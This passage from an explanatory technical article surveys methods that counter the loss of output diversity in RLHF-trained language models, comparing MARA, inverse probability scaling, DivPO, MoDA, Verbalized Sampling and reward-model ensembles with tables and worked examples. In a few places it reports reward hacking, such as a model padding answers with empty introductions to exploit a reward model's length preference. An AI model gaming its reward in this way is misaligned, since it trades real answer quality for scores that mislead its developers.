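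Preserving the order of the answers doesn't prevent the model from giving bad ones, though. In this example, the combined probability of the ten unlikely answers rises from 15% to 34% with ordinary temperature and to 43% with whole-answer temperature. Evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and compared three measures of quality with three of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature for all nine pairs of measures. For six of the nine, it also beat samplers that cut off the least likely tokens. Quality still fell as α rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense, even when α was eleven times β. On easy and medium mathematics problems, ordinary DPO remained better.

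#### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues aim for a policy that gives all good answers the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards in each batch before an otherwise normal training step:

1. Choose a threshold τ. Answers with a reward of at least τ count as good.
2. Among the good answers, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
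3. Leave the rewards of all answers below the threshold unchanged.
4. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).

The adjustment raises the rewards of rarer good answers by exactly enough to offset their low reference probability. In the cat example, Smoky is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. Ash's reward rises from 0.5 to 1.14 and Misty's from 0.5 to 1.35. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) now gives 2.96 for all three names, so they have equal shares in the target.

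The method ignores quality differences above the threshold, so Smoky loses the advantage that raters gave it. It also equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas. If a model can recommend coffee in one sentence and tea in a thousand equally good ones, giving each sentence the same probability means that it recommends coffee only about 0.1% of the time.

MARA's results on open-ended chat were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues built it on RLOO, one of the two standard methods in their earlier comparison, and tried it with both forward and reverse KL penalties. They measured test reward with a second reward model that was not used in training.

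| | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised test reward and variety of wording, but variety of meaning was no greater than with RLOO and stayed below the starting model's. The forward version's lead over RLOO in distinct answers is about two standard errors, while the reverse version's lead could easily be chance. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but they fell into fewer structurally distinct groups (59 against 67). One would expect both results from a method that spreads probability over individual outputs.

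#### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to common answers being reinforced more because the policy produces them more often. They divide each answer's reward by its frequency in the current group of samples. Suppose a model is asked to choose the number 1 or 2, and in eight samples it chooses 1 six times and 2 twice. If every answer earns a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1/0.75 = 1.33 for the number 1 and 1/0.25 = 4 for the number 2, so the rarer answer is reinforced more strongly each time it appears. Without a KL penalty, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

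The method was tested on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, all of them listed. The table shows the share of these solutions that the trained language models found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 60.7% |

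These are the largest gains in variety from any of the four rewritten objectives, but the puzzles suit the method. A program can check whether two puzzle solutions are the same. Two chat answers almost never match word for word, so a developer would first have to decide which ones express the same idea. The frequencies are also noisy in small groups. On the causal task, the share of solutions found ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, depending on the group size and the limit on how far rewards could be scaled up. Sinha and colleagues add that the method doesn't directly fit PPO with a learned value estimate, a common setup for RLHF.

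Rewards learned from comparisons pose another problem for inverse scaling because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every cat name's reward leaves all predicted preferences unchanged but changes the method's target from 50% Smoky and no Pebble to 33% Smoky and 17% Pebble. The method needs rewards with a meaningful zero, such as those for puzzles.

### Changing the data or the reward

Developers can also keep the same algorithm but choose different training pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), or DivPO, samples several answers to a prompt and uses a reward threshold to sort them into an acceptable group and a poor one. The preferred answer is the most unusual in the acceptable group, and the rejected answer is the most common in the poor group. If the acceptable names are Smoky, Smoky, Smoky and Misty, the preferred answer is Misty. Training then uses the ordinary DPO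 loss. Rejecting a common answer may also limit squeezing, since lowering the probability of a likely answer tends to spread probability out.

Picking unusual answers can also mean picking bad ones. *DIVE* (2025), which trains a model repeatedly on its own solutions, removes extreme outliers before choosing a varied set. In its preliminary experiments, variety among the chosen pairs affected the trained model more than variety in the pool they came from. Sampling more answers therefore helps little if the selected ones are still similar.

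Another approach is to reward diversity directly. DARLING, a reinforcement learning method, multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. This risks letting diversity make up for lower quality. For example, an answer with quality 0.6 and diversity 0.5 earns 0.30, more than the 0.18 earned by an answer with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.2.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tries to prevent this by separating the two. Its method, MoDA, adds a numbered role such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. The model writes one answer in each of six roles and is trained on all six. Each answer receives a quality reward. If its quality passes a threshold set by the starting model's answers to the same prompt, it also receives a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar of the other five. Further penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, which are easy ways to make answers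 look different.

The paper compared MoDA with DivPO and DARLING on Qwen3-8B. Diversity below is the average embedding distance on four sets of creative and scientific prompts, and accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

| | Diversity, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning off | Diversity, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.164 | 62.9% | 0.174 | 75.8% |
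| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% | 0.218 | 71.7% |
| DARLING | 0.312 | 57.9% | – | – |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 0.695 | 76.8% |

More than four fifths of the rise in accuracy with reasoning off comes from two multiple-choice tests, and with reasoning on, the rise is only one point. The quality of the varied answers also fell in places. On NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests, MoDA with reasoning on tripled the embedding distance, but the quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39.

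In one of the paper's examples, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book. The six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". On another base model, training exploited the reward model's preference for long answers by adding empty introductions.

Users can leave out the roles to get the model's normal single answer, which suits factual questions. Numbered roles in the prompt were not enough without training, since the trained model's embedding distance was 77% higher than the untrained model's with the same roles.

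### Changing only the prompt or the sampling

Users who can't retrain a model can ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the prompt requests five answers, each with a probability. They argue that training narrows the response to each kind of request separately. The most typical response to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. Asking only for answers with low probabilities increases the variety further.

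On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity on the poem task at successive stages of training the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary request, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30%, and the score after DPO was about 67% of the base model's.

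Much of the effect can come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for over 90% of the gain, whereas for stories it accounts for almost none.

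The added variety was useful for producing training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each and trained three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% without this extra training. It fell to 30.6% with the repetitive questions produced by requesting one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

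The basic version of the prompt lowers the quality of individual answers, especially in smaller models. Longer lists lower it further, so the experiments mostly used lists of five answers. Larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity.

In random-string prompting, the model writes a random string and uses it as a source of randomness when choosing its answer. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, this raised Qwen3-8B's average embedding distance from 0.174 to 0.230 and left its average accuracy about the same. But its instruction-following score fell from 79.7% to 61.9%, and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 0.46. Random-string prompting also produced only 16 distinct shades of blue in 100 attempts, compared with 18 for the unmodified model and 40 for MoDA.

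Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, and it works best when the answer is a single token. In longer texts, one unlikely token can make everything after it incoherent. Slocum and colleagues show a two-sentence story about a doctor that breaks down into fragments of computer code at a temperature of 1.4. Moderate temperatures still help alongside other methods. Zhang and colleagues found that combining temperature with Verbalized Sampling balanced quality and diversity better than changing the temperature alone.

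### Can a prompt recover what training removed?

The success of Verbalized Sampling is compatible with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights, because the weights determine a separate distribution for every prompt. Training can narrow the distribution for "tell me a joke" and leave the one for "list five jokes with their probabilities" much wider. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning to test whether it caused the narrowing, but they still asked for one answer at a time. Their result rules out removing the reasoning as a fix, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer give other answers.

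Other evidence fits this reading. GPT-4o was more accurate when it described the spread of public opinion than when it answered as one person at a time. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained to favour one side of a question lost the ability to argue for the other side gradually, so a prompt can recover only what training has not yet removed. Verbalized Sampling leaves about a third of the base model's measured diversity unrecovered, though some of that third may have come from low-quality poems.

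The 67% figure may also overstate the recovery. A model writing a list has access to its earlier items and can avoid repeating them, but it has no access to the lists it wrote in other conversations. If it gave the same five ideas in each of six lists, 360 of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 answers would still combine different ideas, so the average distance would be 83% of what 30 different ideas would give. But a user who kept asking would get no new ideas after the first list. Zhang and colleagues did find that the method covered more of the valid answers to questions such as "name a US state", which suggests that the lists are not simply copies of each other. Running the same prompt on every Olmo 3 checkpoint and counting distinct ideas across many lists would show how much variety remains at each stage.

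### Methods that delay over-optimisation

Other remedies protect the policy from errors in the reward. In a reward-model ensemble, developers train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starts or subsets of the data, and give each answer a cautious combined score, such as the lowest. Suppose five models score a padded answer 2.0, 1.8, 0.3, 1.9 and 0.4, and a plain answer between 1.1 and 1.3. The padded answer has the higher average, but its lowest score is 0.3, so the plain answer ranks higher. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when all five have learned from the same raters to favour long answers.

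A stricter penalty limits the damage in another way. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes adding the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

which is never smaller than the KL divergence. It grows with the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), whereas the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. This matters most for answers that the reference model almost never gives, where a reward model has seen the least data.

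In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, as the faulty rewards grow from 100 to 1,000, the KL divergence of the policy that exploits them falls from 0.08 to 0.013, but its chi-squared divergence rises from about 100 to about 1,000. A chi-squared penalty on the exploit therefore grows with the faulty rewards, while a KL penalty shrinks.

The theoretical argument takes three steps:

1. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits the average error on the policy's answers to √((1 + χ²) · ε²).
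2. That limit is itself at most β(1 + χ²)/2 + ε²/(2β), for any positive β.
3. A chi-squared penalty of weight β cancels the part that grows with χ². What remains is an error of order ε²/β, however far the policy moves, plus a small constant.

The KL divergence can't replace χ² here, because it can stay small while χ² is very large. The drawback is having to choose β. If β is too small, the remaining error is large, and if it is too large, the policy can't move far enough to reach better answers.

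Neither remedy rewards variety. If every model in an ensemble scores Smoky slightly higher than other names, a policy with a small β will still output Smoky nearly every time. Cautious scores may even penalise unusual answers, since reward models are likely to score these differently. A chi-squared penalty, like the KL penalty, keeps answers with equal rewards in their original ratio, so it can preserve some of the reference model's variety but can't restore what supervised fine-tuning removed. The same is true of stopping early, for example when token entropy, which Shi and colleagues monitored, begins to fall.

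Some ways of restoring variety can make over-optimisation worse. *SAGE* (2026) notes that weakening the KL penalty in training with checkable rewards can raise the chance of success within many attempts, but often brings reward hacking or lower first-attempt accuracy. MARA has a related weakness in principle. If a reward model wrongly scores a bizarre text above the threshold, the adjusted reward gives that text the same target probability as the best ordinary answer, however improbable it was under the reference model. Training could reinforce the text only if the policy produced it first, and the scores from the second reward model showed no sign of this problem.

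Slocum and colleagues' separate weights can help with both over-optimisation and loss of diversity, because a larger α shrinks the effect of every reward difference, including mistaken ones. If a reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the usual objective with β = 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by 148. Raising α to 0.2 reduces the factor to 12. Raising α also weakens the pull of the reference model, which makes unlikely texts more probable, so a developer still has to find a value that adds variety without letting in too much nonsense.
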